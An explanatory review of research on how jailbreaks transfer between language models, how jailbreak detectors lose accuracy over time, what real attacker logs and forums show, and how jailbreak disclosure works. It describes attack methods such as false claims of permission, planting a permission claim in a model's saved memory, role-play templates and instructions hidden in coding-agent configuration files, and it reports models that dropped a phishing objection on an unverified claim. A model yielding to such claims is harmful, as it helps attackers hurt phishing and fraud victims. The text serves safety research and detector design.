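Similar models often come from the same family, so they probably also share training data and safety training, which could explain why jailbreaks transfer between them. Angell and colleagues made models from different families more alike, and jailbreaks transferred better afterwards. This is evidence that similarity helps cause transfer, although the models may also have become alike in other ways.

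Angell, Brinkmann and He concluded in 2025 that jailbreaks exploit a flaw in how models represent text, and not merely a failure of safety training to generalise. In the published version, *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2026), they go further and describe transfer as a consequence of aligned representations rather than a by-product of safety training. The 2025 experiments don't establish the stronger claim, because none of them varied safety training by itself.

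Other research points to shared representations. In *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery extracted a pattern of activations from one class of jailbreaks and used it to weaken jailbreaks from very different classes, which suggests a common mechanism. Text jailbreaks transfer between models but image jailbreaks don't. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer Across Modalities* proposes that this is because models receive text in a shared form, while each converts images into activations in its own way. *One Leak Away* (2025) reports that a Llama 2 model's activations predicted with about 75% accuracy which jailbreaks would transfer to a fine-tuned version of the model.

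### 150 models from 75 training runs

To find out whether chance differences in training matter, researchers need several models pretrained separately on identical data. Few such models exist because pretraining is expensive. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) uses DataDecide, a public collection of models that covers 25 data recipes. A recipe specifies which source texts to use and how to filter and mix them. For each recipe, the collection includes three base models with one billion parameters. Their pretraining runs differ only in the seed, a number that determines the random starting weights and the order of the data.

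Chang and colleagues gave each of the 75 base models the same safety training twice, with the examples in a different order each time. They sent the resulting 150 models 3,212 prompts, each a harmful request inside a jailbreak, and sampled 20 responses per prompt, or about 9.6 million in total. WildGuard judged whether each response was a refusal. If 7 of a model's 20 responses to a prompt are not refusals, its non-refusal rate for that prompt is 0.35. (They left out incoherent responses.)

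Two models share weaknesses if their non-refusal rates are high on the same prompts and low on the same prompts. Chang and colleagues measured this with the Pearson correlation, which is 1 if one model's rates plotted against the other's form a straight upward line and 0 if the rates have no linear relationship.

### Correcting for sampling noise

Even two identical models would have a measured correlation below 1, because 20 responses give only a rough estimate of each prompt's non-refusal rate. If the true rate is 0.5, one model might give 8 non-refusals and the other 12.

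The correction starts by measuring how well each model agrees with itself. Chang and colleagues calculated every prompt's rate from the odd-numbered responses and again from the even-numbered ones, then correlated the two sets of rates. If *h* is that correlation, the reliability of the rates based on all 20 responses is

reliability = 2*h* / (1 + *h*).

The corrected correlation between models A and B is then

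corrected correlation = measured correlation / √(reliability of A × reliability of B).

For example, if *h* is 0.90 for both models, both have a reliability of 0.947. Correcting for this raises a measured correlation of 0.93 to 0.98, and one of 0.77 to 0.81. The actual values for one data recipe were close to these.

Chang and colleagues tested the method by repeating the safety training of twelve models with the same base model and the same order of examples. The method passed, with an average corrected correlation of 0.9999 between the originals and the repeats.

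### What carries over to another run

| What two models share | Corrected correlation | Reliable prompts that are also reliable on the other model | Pairs with the same best template | Leads of 10–20 points that reverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining run and data | 0.984 | 75.0% | 67% | 2.2% |
| Data only | 0.811 | 60.9% | 27% | 25.3% |
| Neither | 0.779 | 58.7% | – | 26.6% |

(All the models had the same safety training, apart from the order of the examples.)

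A new pretraining run on the same data lowered the correlation by 0.173, and changing the data as well lowered it by only another 0.032. The three correlations were in the same order for all 25 recipes. Chang and colleagues had predicted that changing the data would have at least as large an effect as a new run.

A prompt counts as reliable on a model if it avoids a refusal at least nine times in ten. The reported figures imply that about 22% of the prompts were reliable on a typical model. If two models were unrelated, a prompt reliable on one would be reliable on the other about 22% of the time, so even the 58.7% for models with different data is a strong overlap. The 75.0% for models from the same run understates their agreement, because a prompt no longer counts as reliable if it falls from 18 successes in 20 to 17. Among those models, only one case in about 241,000 had a success rate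 of at least 90% on one model and at most 10% on the other.

The template results come from 1,212 of the prompts, which combine 91 templates with 300 harmful requests. The best template on one model remained the best in 67% of model pairs after a new round of safety training, but in only 27% after a new pretraining run. Each template appeared in 5 to 24 prompts, so some changes in which template ranked first are due to chance or to the particular requests. Larger leads were more stable, but when one template led another by more than 20 percentage points, the order reversed in 8.9% of cases after a new pretraining run, compared with 0.05% for models from the same run.

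Some templates work well on nearly every model, and some requests are easy to get answered. When Chang and colleagues subtracted these general effects, the correlation was still 0.946 within a run but fell to 0.421 between runs on the same data. Runs differ most in which template works with which request.

A separate comparison covered twelve models: three base models from one data recipe, each with four rounds of safety training. Of the 3,212 prompts, 151 (4.7%) worked reliably on all twelve, and another 215 (6.7%) worked no more than 10% of the time on any of them. Across all 150 models and 25 recipes, only 0.4% of prompts were reliable on every model. The standard gets harder to meet with each added model, because a prompt is excluded if it works only 85% of the time on even one of them.

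The data recipe had more influence on how often a model failed to refuse than on which prompts it failed on. It accounted for about 49% of the variation in the models' average failure rates (95% interval 12% to 70%). This result depends on the judge. When Qwen3Guard replaced WildGuard, the data's share was only 23% and the pretraining run's was larger.

### An accident in the literal sense

Chang and colleagues also repeated one pretraining run twice with the same seed, data and code. Models built on the original run and these reruns had an average correlation of 0.844. This is only slightly above the 0.814 for runs of the same recipe with different seeds, and far below the 0.985 for models built on a single run.

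The likely cause is that graphics processors don't always add numbers in the same order, which produces tiny rounding differences. In a short test, the weights of supposedly identical runs already differed after the first training step. By the end of full pretraining, a rerun's weights were about 94% as far from the original's as the weights of a run with a different seed. A developer who lost a base model and retrained it in exactly the same way would probably get a model with somewhat different weaknesses.

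Part of the difference between runs comes from how strongly each model's refusal signal responds to a given prompt. Chang and colleagues measured how far the activations for each prompt pointed in a direction associated with refusing. For each prompt, they then set this number in one model to its value in a model from another run. The edit raised the two models' agreement on which prompts to refuse about halfway from the level typical of separate runs to the level of models from the same run. When they assigned the values to the wrong prompts, the two models became less alike than before the edit. They tested this on only one data recipe.

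### New safety examples on the same base model

In the comparisons so far, the safety examples stayed the same, but a real update often changes them. Chang and colleagues therefore replaced the 110,800 safety examples, about 13% of the examples in the fine-tuning stage, with the same number from other public collections. They did this mainly for the three base models of one recipe.

Models built on the same base model but with different safety examples had a correlation of 0.558, compared with 0.811 for new pretraining runs with the same safety examples. Chang and colleagues had predicted the opposite. Because of this result, they limit their conclusion about pretraining runs to cases where the safety training stays fixed. The run still had some influence, since the correlation fell to 0.470 when both the base model and the safety examples differed.

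The drop came almost entirely from one source of prompts:

| Models compared | WildJailbreak prompts | HarmBench jailbreak templates |
|---|---|---|
| New pretraining run, same safety examples | 0.854 | 0.773 |
| Same pretraining run, new safety examples | 0.390 | 0.821 |

The original safety examples included 49,965 from WildJailbreak's own training set, and the replacements included none. So the models' weaknesses on WildJailbreak prompts seem to have depended on training with similar prompts, as the safety-training explanation predicts. On the HarmBench templates, a new pretraining run made slightly more difference than new safety examples did.

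But a simple account of gaps in safety training doesn't fit all the results. Chang and colleagues expected the models to be more vulnerable without the WildJailbreak examples, but the average non-refusal rate on all the jailbreak prompts fell from 49% to 25%. The new examples contained the same number of refusals of harmful requests, so additional refusals cannot explain the improvement.

### How far to trust the judge

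WildGuard missed many refusals. Two of the researchers labelled 400 responses by hand, without seeing WildGuard's verdicts, and agreed with only 52.8% of its non-refusal verdicts. It recognised 97.7% of the responses that they considered non-refusals. Correcting for the false verdicts lowers the average non-refusal rate across the 150 models from 52.8% to 27.8%. (The two figures of 52.8% match by coincidence.)

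If the judge inflated every rate by the same factor, the correlations would not change. Errors on particular prompts are a bigger worry. Two models from the same run often write nearly identical responses, so the judge may mislabel both in the same way and make the models look more alike than they are.

To check for this, the same two researchers labelled 1,200 responses from four models to 100 prompts. Their labels gave an average correlation of 0.635 between models from the same pretraining run and 0.479 between models from separate runs. Both figures are lower than in the main results because this check used only three responses per prompt and no noise correction. The difference between them is 0.156 (95% interval 0.036 to 0.294), compared with 0.203 using the judge's labels on the same responses. The pretraining run probably does have an effect, but its size is uncertain. Qwen3Guard also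 gave the same order across the full set of models, with correlations of 0.987, 0.842 and 0.815.

The hand-labelled check doesn't cover the template rankings or the reliable prompts. A prompt would count as a reliable jailbreak if it regularly produced polite evasions that WildGuard failed to recognise as refusals. A response that isn't a refusal may also be useless to an attacker, so the 4.7% figure doesn't measure the share of prompts that reliably extract harmful help.

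### Whether the two studies conflict

Angell and colleagues found that transfer is predictable, while Chang and colleagues found that models trained in the same way have different weaknesses. These results are compatible because they concern different parts of the ranking of prompts. Among the 150 models, the 10% of prompts that worked best on one model worked 93% as often on a model from another run with the same data, and 92% as often on a model trained on different data. How well a prompt works on one model would therefore predict its success on another well.

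AUROC mostly measures how well prompts that work are separated from prompts that don't, and it depends little on the order among the best ones. The best-template comparison depends entirely on that order. The full ranking of the 91 templates partly carried over, though a new run changed the order, especially at the top. The corrected rank correlation was 0.741 between runs on the same data and 0.713 between recipes, compared with 0.980 within a run.

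The internal evidence also fits both studies. The directions associated with refusal in separate runs were almost at right angles to each other, which is one reason a probe fitted to one model's activations can't be reused on another model without adjustment. But after a suitable rotation, a direction from one run had a broadly similar effect on refusals in 11 of 12 models from other runs. The similarity measure Angell and colleagues used ignores rotation, so it could rate such models as similar. Applying it to the 150 models, whose weights are public, would test whether differences in similarity explain the fall from 0.984 to 0.811.

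Shared data may still matter, even though changing the data recipe had a small effect. All 25 recipes come from a handful of large text collections, and this overlap may account for part of the 0.779 correlation. The identical safety training and model design may also contribute. The recipe with the strictest filter, which kept the 3% of documents that a classifier for educational text rated highest, had an average correlation of only 0.647 with the others.

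### What to expect from a model update

These results come from models with one billion parameters, so applying them to commercial models is an extrapolation. If an update keeps both the base model and the safety examples, nearly all known jailbreaks should work about as often as before, and the most effective ones should mostly stay the most effective. If it keeps the base model but changes the safety examples, how well a jailbreak works afterward probably depends on how closely it resembles the old and new examples. In that case, earlier red-teaming results could be badly out of date.

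If the update has a new base model, many strong jailbreaks should still work to some extent, but the most effective one will probably be different. The developer would need to repeat the red-teaming even after retraining on the same data. Small changes in the overall success rate would also be hard to interpret. A single model's average non-refusal rate typically differed from its recipe's long-run average by 3.4 percentage points, so a new version could look a few points safer by chance.

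Real updates usually change more than one thing, which should reduce the overlap further. Chang and colleagues compared their 150 models with OLMo 2 1B, a separately developed model with nearly the same safety training. The average correlation was 0.636, below the 0.779 between models from different recipes. Model size also appears to matter. With one data recipe, the correlation with OLMo was 0.672 for models with one billion parameters and 0.318 for models with 150 million parameters.

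It is unclear how the effect of a new run changes with model size. A new run lowered the correlation by 0.204 at 150 million parameters, 0.211 at 300 million and 0.171 at one billion. When Chang and colleagues counted harmful answers instead of non-refusals, the effect grew with size. Leading commercial models refuse far more often than these small ones, are protected by separate detectors, and may have been trained against specific public jailbreaks. Any of these differences could make old attacks fail sooner than the experiments suggest, although some commercial versions have been easier to jailbreak than their predecessors.

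Users often don't know whether an update has a new base model, but the pattern of successful jailbreaks might reveal it. When the safety examples stayed the same, non-refusal rates on 50 random prompts identified a model's pretraining run among all 75 about 98% of the time. With different safety examples, 50 prompts identified the run only 14% of the time. The full set of 3,211 usable prompts still identified the run for all twelve models tested, but some margins were very small.

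## Records of jailbreaks in real use and how detectors age

Controlled experiments can show which jailbreaks would work on a new model, but not which ones people use. Researchers study real use through prompts shared online, archived votes, chat logs that attackers exposed by accident, and the traffic that deployed detectors screen. The most detailed public records come from 2023, when most shared jailbreaks targeted early versions of ChatGPT.

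### 1,405 jailbreaks from 2023

In *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) collected 15,140 prompts shared on Reddit, Discord, websites and in public datasets between December 2022 and December 2023. They identified 1,405 jailbreaks and grouped them by similar wording. About 91% of the 131 groups had fewer than nine prompts. On average, two accounts shared the prompts in each of these small groups over 42 days. In the 11 larger groups, an average of 24 accounts shared the prompts over 208 days.

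Shen and colleagues suggest that people copy and vary the prompts that work, while the others soon disappear. This is plausible, but the lifespans alone don't prove it. A lifespan runs from a group's first appearance to its last, so a group with more prompts is more likely to include a late one, whether or not the prompts work. The record also stops in December 2023, when some of the large groups were still active.

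Shen and colleagues tested five prompts from each large group on the March 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Five of the 55 prompts succeeded more than 95% of the time on both models. The oldest of the five had been online for over 240 days, though it may have worked for a shorter or longer time. Stevens, in *New Bitsight Research Shows AI Abuse Is Moving Beyond the Jailbreak Prompt*, reports that prompts from 2023 were still circulating on underground forums surveyed from July 2025 to July 2026, but notes that much of the early copy-and-paste material often didn't work.

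Records of whole conversations avoid this problem because they include the model's replies. *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian, 2025) covers 2.2 million conversations from six public collections. Jailbreak attempts were about as complex as ordinary conversations. In WildChat, the only collection suitable for tracking changes over time, the toxicity of users' messages stayed roughly level. The toxicity of the replies fell in June 2023 and mostly stayed down, which Creo and colleagues attribute to updates to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

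However, they counted a conversation as a jailbreak attempt if an automated classifier scored the user's text as toxic. That rule includes insults but misses polite requests for weapon instructions, so the trend is better evidence about abusive language than about jailbreaks.

### Reconstructing daily use from votes

In *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) built a dataset to test detectors on a changing mix of attacks. Privacy rules kept them from using companies' real traffic, so they substituted 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless queries from February to December 2023. The harmless queries came from WildChat. About 900 of the jailbreaks came from Shen and colleagues' collection and were relabelled by hand. The other 3,000 came from a simulation based on JailbreakChat, a website where users voted for the jailbreaks that worked.

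The simulation had four steps:

1. Piet and colleagues took 188 archived copies of the website and estimated each prompt's net votes (upvotes minus downvotes) for the days in between.
2. They treated a prompt as new on the day it received the most net votes, and ignored its earlier votes.
3. For each day, they drew ten prompts at random. Each draw had an even chance of representing a novice, who favours prompts with many votes, or an experienced user, who favours prompts whose votes are rising fastest.
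4. They inserted a different harmful request into each prompt.

Suppose one prompt has 300 net votes and gains 1 a day, while another has 100 and gains 9 a day. A novice picks the first prompt 75% of the time and an experienced user 10% of the time, so it makes up 42.5% of that day's simulated attacks on average.

The simulation is probably a fair guide to the order in which these prompts became popular but a poor one to how often people used them, because it relies on votes rather than recorded uses and assumes an even split between novices and experienced users. Every day has ten draws, so the data can't show whether attacks became more or less common. The 3,000 simulated attacks also come from only 76 templates.

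The later months are the least certain because, according to Shen and colleagues, JailbreakChat stopped updating after May 2023. If so, later changes in the simulated attacks reflect votes on old prompts, and any new attacks come only from the other 900. The simulated mix may therefore have changed more slowly than the real one. Piet and colleagues also left out multi-turn attacks, jailbreaks written for a single request, and attackers who adapt to the detector.

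Jailbreaks make up about 17% of the finished dataset. Piet and colleagues looked for jailbreaks hidden in the WildChat queries and found 54, or about 0.3%. They read only the queries that had drawn a toxic reply from a test model, so the true share could be higher.

### A detector trained once

Piet and colleagues trained a detector, a small Llama model, on the first month of data with human labels. They then compared three ways of running it over the following months:

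- They never retrained it.
- They retrained it every week, with human labels for all the new prompts.
- They retrained it every week on its own labels. Each week's detector labelled the new prompts, and the next version learned from those labels as if they were correct.

The table gives the share of jailbreaks that each version missed when it flagged 1% or 0.1% of harmless queries.

| Detector | Missed at 1% false positives | Missed at 0.1% false positives | Missed in the last month, at 0.1% |
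|---|---|---|---|
| Never retrained | 2.0% | 4.2% | 5.5% |
| Retrained weekly, human labels | 0.2% | 0.3% | – |
| Retrained weekly, own labels | 0.2% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

The detector that was never retrained missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at the start and 5.5% nine months later, about a 27-fold increase. Retraining recovered nearly all of the loss, even without new human labels. The exact size of the decline is uncertain because the 5.5% comes from a single run, and the 4.2% figure had a margin of 2 percentage points either way across ten repeats.

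An operator whose staff review only flagged conversations could easily overlook this kind of decline. Suppose a million conversations include 1,000 attacks and the detector flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. At first it catches 998 attacks and misses 2. Nine months later it catches 945 and misses 55. It raises about 1,000 false alarms both times, so its precision falls only from 50% to 49%.

If a company published the original miss rate of 0.2% and never updated it, the figure would be badly out of date by then. A confidence interval wouldn't help, because it too would come from a test on the old attacks. The company needs to publish the figure with a date and a description of the attacks tested, and to repeat the test on recent attacks.

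Piet and colleagues compared detectors at the same false-positive rate, but an operator has to choose a threshold before seeing the traffic it will apply to. The false-positive rate at that threshold can drift too, as it did when Tehabsim and colleagues moved from curated prompts to real users' prompts.

### When a detector can't teach itself

Training a detector on its own labels worked because each week's jailbreaks resembled those of the week before. It worked less well when Piet and colleagues started with one week of human labels instead of a month. At a false-positive rate of 0.3%, that detector missed 2.7% of jailbreaks when retrained weekly and 4.5% when retrained every two months, the same as with no retraining. Weekly retraining on human labels kept the miss rate at 0.2%.

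The retrained detector did much worse on unfamiliar attacks. Piet and colleagues tested it on GCG and AutoDAN, two automated methods that search for text that makes a model comply. It caught only 14% of the GCG attacks that produced harmful replies and 10% of the AutoDAN ones. Further training on its own labels could make this worse, because the detector would label the attacks it missed as harmless and the next version would be trained on those wrong labels.

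Their second method, active monitoring, tests what a prompt does instead of how it looks. If a reply seems harmful, a language model separates the suspected template from the request inside it. The system then inserts ten other harmful requests into the template and sends the resulting prompts to a test model. If the replies cover at least five kinds of harm, the system flags the template as a jailbreak.

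Active monitoring caught 79% of successful GCG attacks and 51% of successful AutoDAN attacks. On the main dataset it missed 4.1% of successful jailbreaks at a false-positive rate of 1%, so it was worse than the retrained detector at catching familiar attacks. Its main use would be to find new attacks for people to label. The alarm that Qian and colleagues propose for unfamiliar sources of attacks has a similar purpose.

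### A commercial detector in spring 2026

More recent evidence comes from Sangfor, a Chinese security company that deployed a new version of its guard model on 30 March 2026. Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, describe what got past it between April and June. As examples, they tested it on three jailbreak techniques and on three kinds of harmful content that its training had not covered, using test sets built mainly from customers' traffic.

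An outdated detector can block too much as well as too little. The March version caught only 42.6% of requests for help with gambling and flagged 17.8% of harmless messages on the subject. After retraining, it caught 98.9% and flagged 1.5%. On role-play prompts, the March version caught 97.4% of the harmful ones but also flagged 66.9% of the harmless ones. Retraining cut that false-positive rate to 1.7% and left the detection rate almost unchanged.

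These weaknesses barely showed on standard benchmarks. On six public test sets, F1 scores ranged from 77.0 to 93.7 for the March version and from 76.8 to 94.7 for the final version. On the six new threats, they ranged from 21.6 to 84.1 for the March version and from 96.2 to 99.2 for the final version.

These figures don't measure how fast a typical detector ages, because Ming and colleagues chose threats that had got past this one. Some of the weaknesses must have existed from the start, since role-play is one of the oldest jailbreak techniques. To measure ageing directly, Sangfor would need to label random samples of traffic from successive months and track one version's error rates on them.

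Ming and colleagues automated most of the retraining. Fixing a threat took 16 to 24 hours, compared with 40 to 90 hours by hand. These times are measured from when staff confirmed the threat, so they leave out how long the attack worked before anyone noticed. The system handled 14 of 15 threats in the period, failing on an attack in a language with little training data.

### Chat logs that attackers left exposed

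In August 2026 Cisco Talos, Cisco's threat research group, published an analysis of prompt logs from people who used AI for hacking and fraud. Coding tools such as Claude Code and Codex save such logs on the user's machine. According to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026), the attackers had exposed theirs online by mistake.

Talos found that most of the time, the user simply claimed to have permission and the model complied. It found no sophisticated encoding. Users often said they owned the target, or that the work was part of a hacking competition or a bug bounty, in which a company pays outsiders to report flaws. Some split a task across several sessions. One wrote a claim of permission into the model's saved memory so that it would apply to every later session.

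In one log, a user wanted to send "account update" emails to people who had probably never had an account. The model objected that this was close to phishing, but dropped the objection without asking for proof when the user claimed that the recipients were former members of the site. Models sometimes resisted. One pushed back repeatedly against a user who appeared to control nearly 2,000 Android televisions and wanted to use them to flood targets with traffic, but only after writing the basic tool. Another user switched to a model without safeguards after being refused.

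False claims of permission are hard to detect because many security professionals do have permission to test systems and describe their work in the same words. A detector that looks for jailbreak wording has little to match, and one that blocked every such claim would block many legitimate testers. Talos could not always tell true claims from false ones either, and says some people in its logs may have been doing authorised work.

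### Who is missing from the logs

Talos doesn't give the number of logs or a count for each method, so we can't convert "most of the time" to a percentage. The sample is also biased towards careless people, since careful attackers don't leave their logs online. Careful attackers may use more elaborate jailbreaks, so the logs are weak evidence that those are rare. The logs may also overstate success, because someone who gives up after the first refusal leaves little to analyse, but they are still good evidence that simple claims can work.

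Forum data has a similar bias. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest January-February 2026* (2026) notes that the more capable attackers leave far fewer traces on forums.

In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. The share they rated as medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the period to 56% in the second, though they say better detection may have contributed. They recorded what the attackers asked for, most often help with malware, but not the wording that got past the safeguards.

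Guru and colleagues could study only attackers whom Anthropic caught, and they chose the accounts with the most detailed evidence. Talos was limited to attackers who exposed their logs, so neither sample includes attackers who escaped Anthropic's detection and kept their logs private.

### Why a pattern becomes established

Because jailbreaks can be copied, a few skilled people can supply many others. Of the 803 accounts that shared jailbreaks in Shen and colleagues' collection, 632 did so only once, while 28 kept revising and sharing them for more than 100 days. The most active account shared 36 over 250 days and quickly moved from GPT-3.5 to newer models such as GPT-4 and Bard. Such revision can keep a technique working after its first wording fails. FAR.AI's new combinations of public techniques still worked on some 2026 models.

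JailbreakChat listed the prompts with the most votes first, so newcomers were most likely to see, try and vote for prompts that were already popular.

A claim of permission also takes only one sentence and no technical skill, so an attacker has little reason to try anything harder until it fails. In a red-teaming challenge that Giarrusso and colleagues analysed, impersonation or fictional scenarios were the most common approach, used in 51% of the adversarial dialogues. But another family, which they call data poisoning, had the highest success rate, at 17.2%.

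### Reports that developers never receive

A jailbreak also lasts longer if the developer doesn't hear about it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, argue that outside researchers often have no safe way to report one. Testing for harmful answers can break a developer's rules and so expose researchers to legal risk. Among the leading developers, only OpenAI and Anthropic offer specific routes for reporting jailbreaks. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (the developer of Grok) exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws.

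For jailbreaks that concern chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, OpenAI and Anthropic require researchers to apply and sign a non-disclosure agreement. Researchers need Anthropic's consent to discuss even a jailbreak it has already fixed. The agreements also leave unclear whether a researcher may warn a second company whose model has the same weakness.

In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed Grok's developer about a universal jailbreak, with evidence that it had produced step-by-step guidance on making a chemical weapon. The only response was an automated reply.

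Google says it excludes jailbreaks because fixing them takes long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree, because some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. Sangfor's results support their view for separate detectors, since its system starts from about 30 examples and usually needs a day or less.

Publishing a jailbreak before the developer fixes it gives attackers something to copy, so Barton-Cooper and Gleave favour a temporary embargo and an independent body that would pass each report to every affected company. Anthropic's newer programme for cybersecurity jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5 is closer to this proposal. Researchers don't have to sign a non-disclosure agreement, may publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic, and may tell other developers.

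The argument is based on company policies and the two researchers' own experience. It includes no data on how long fixes take, so it doesn't show how much longer jailbreaks keep working because of poor reporting. Gleave leads FAR.AI, which tests models for developers, and so has a professional interest in the subject.

### Patching the prompts that everyone shares

Popularity also makes a prompt easier for developers to find and block. When Shen and colleagues retested their 55 prompts on the version of ChatGPT that OpenAI released on 6 November 2023, 39 of them (71%) succeeded less than 10% of the time. The researchers take this as a sign of an undisclosed safeguard.

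The fix depended heavily on exact wording. The most effective prompts succeeded 47.7% of the time on the new version, but 77.8% of the time after Shen and colleagues changed 5% of the words, and 85.7% after they changed 10%.

Some users tried to avoid patches by keeping their prompts private. Members of one Discord group asked others not to post its jailbreaks publicly, and the prompts took 109 days to reach public websites and 142 days to reach Reddit. Public archives may therefore miss the prompts that people guard most closely, or record them months late.

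Sharing jailbreaks publicly has since become harder. In December 2025 Reddit banned its main forum for ChatGPT jailbreaks, which had over 229,000 users according to PiunikaWeb (2025), up from about 13,500 in Shen and colleagues' 2023 data. Check Point Research reports that in early 2026, people who asked for Claude jailbreaks on criminal forums were told that easy public prompts were no longer available. New ones were costly to develop because Anthropic kept closing the accounts used to develop them.

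Check Point Research also found attackers turning to the configuration files that coding agents read for instructions. Like the claims of permission in the Talos logs, this approach doesn't depend on one widely shared prompt. Each attacker can word the instructions differently, so developers have no fixed text to block.
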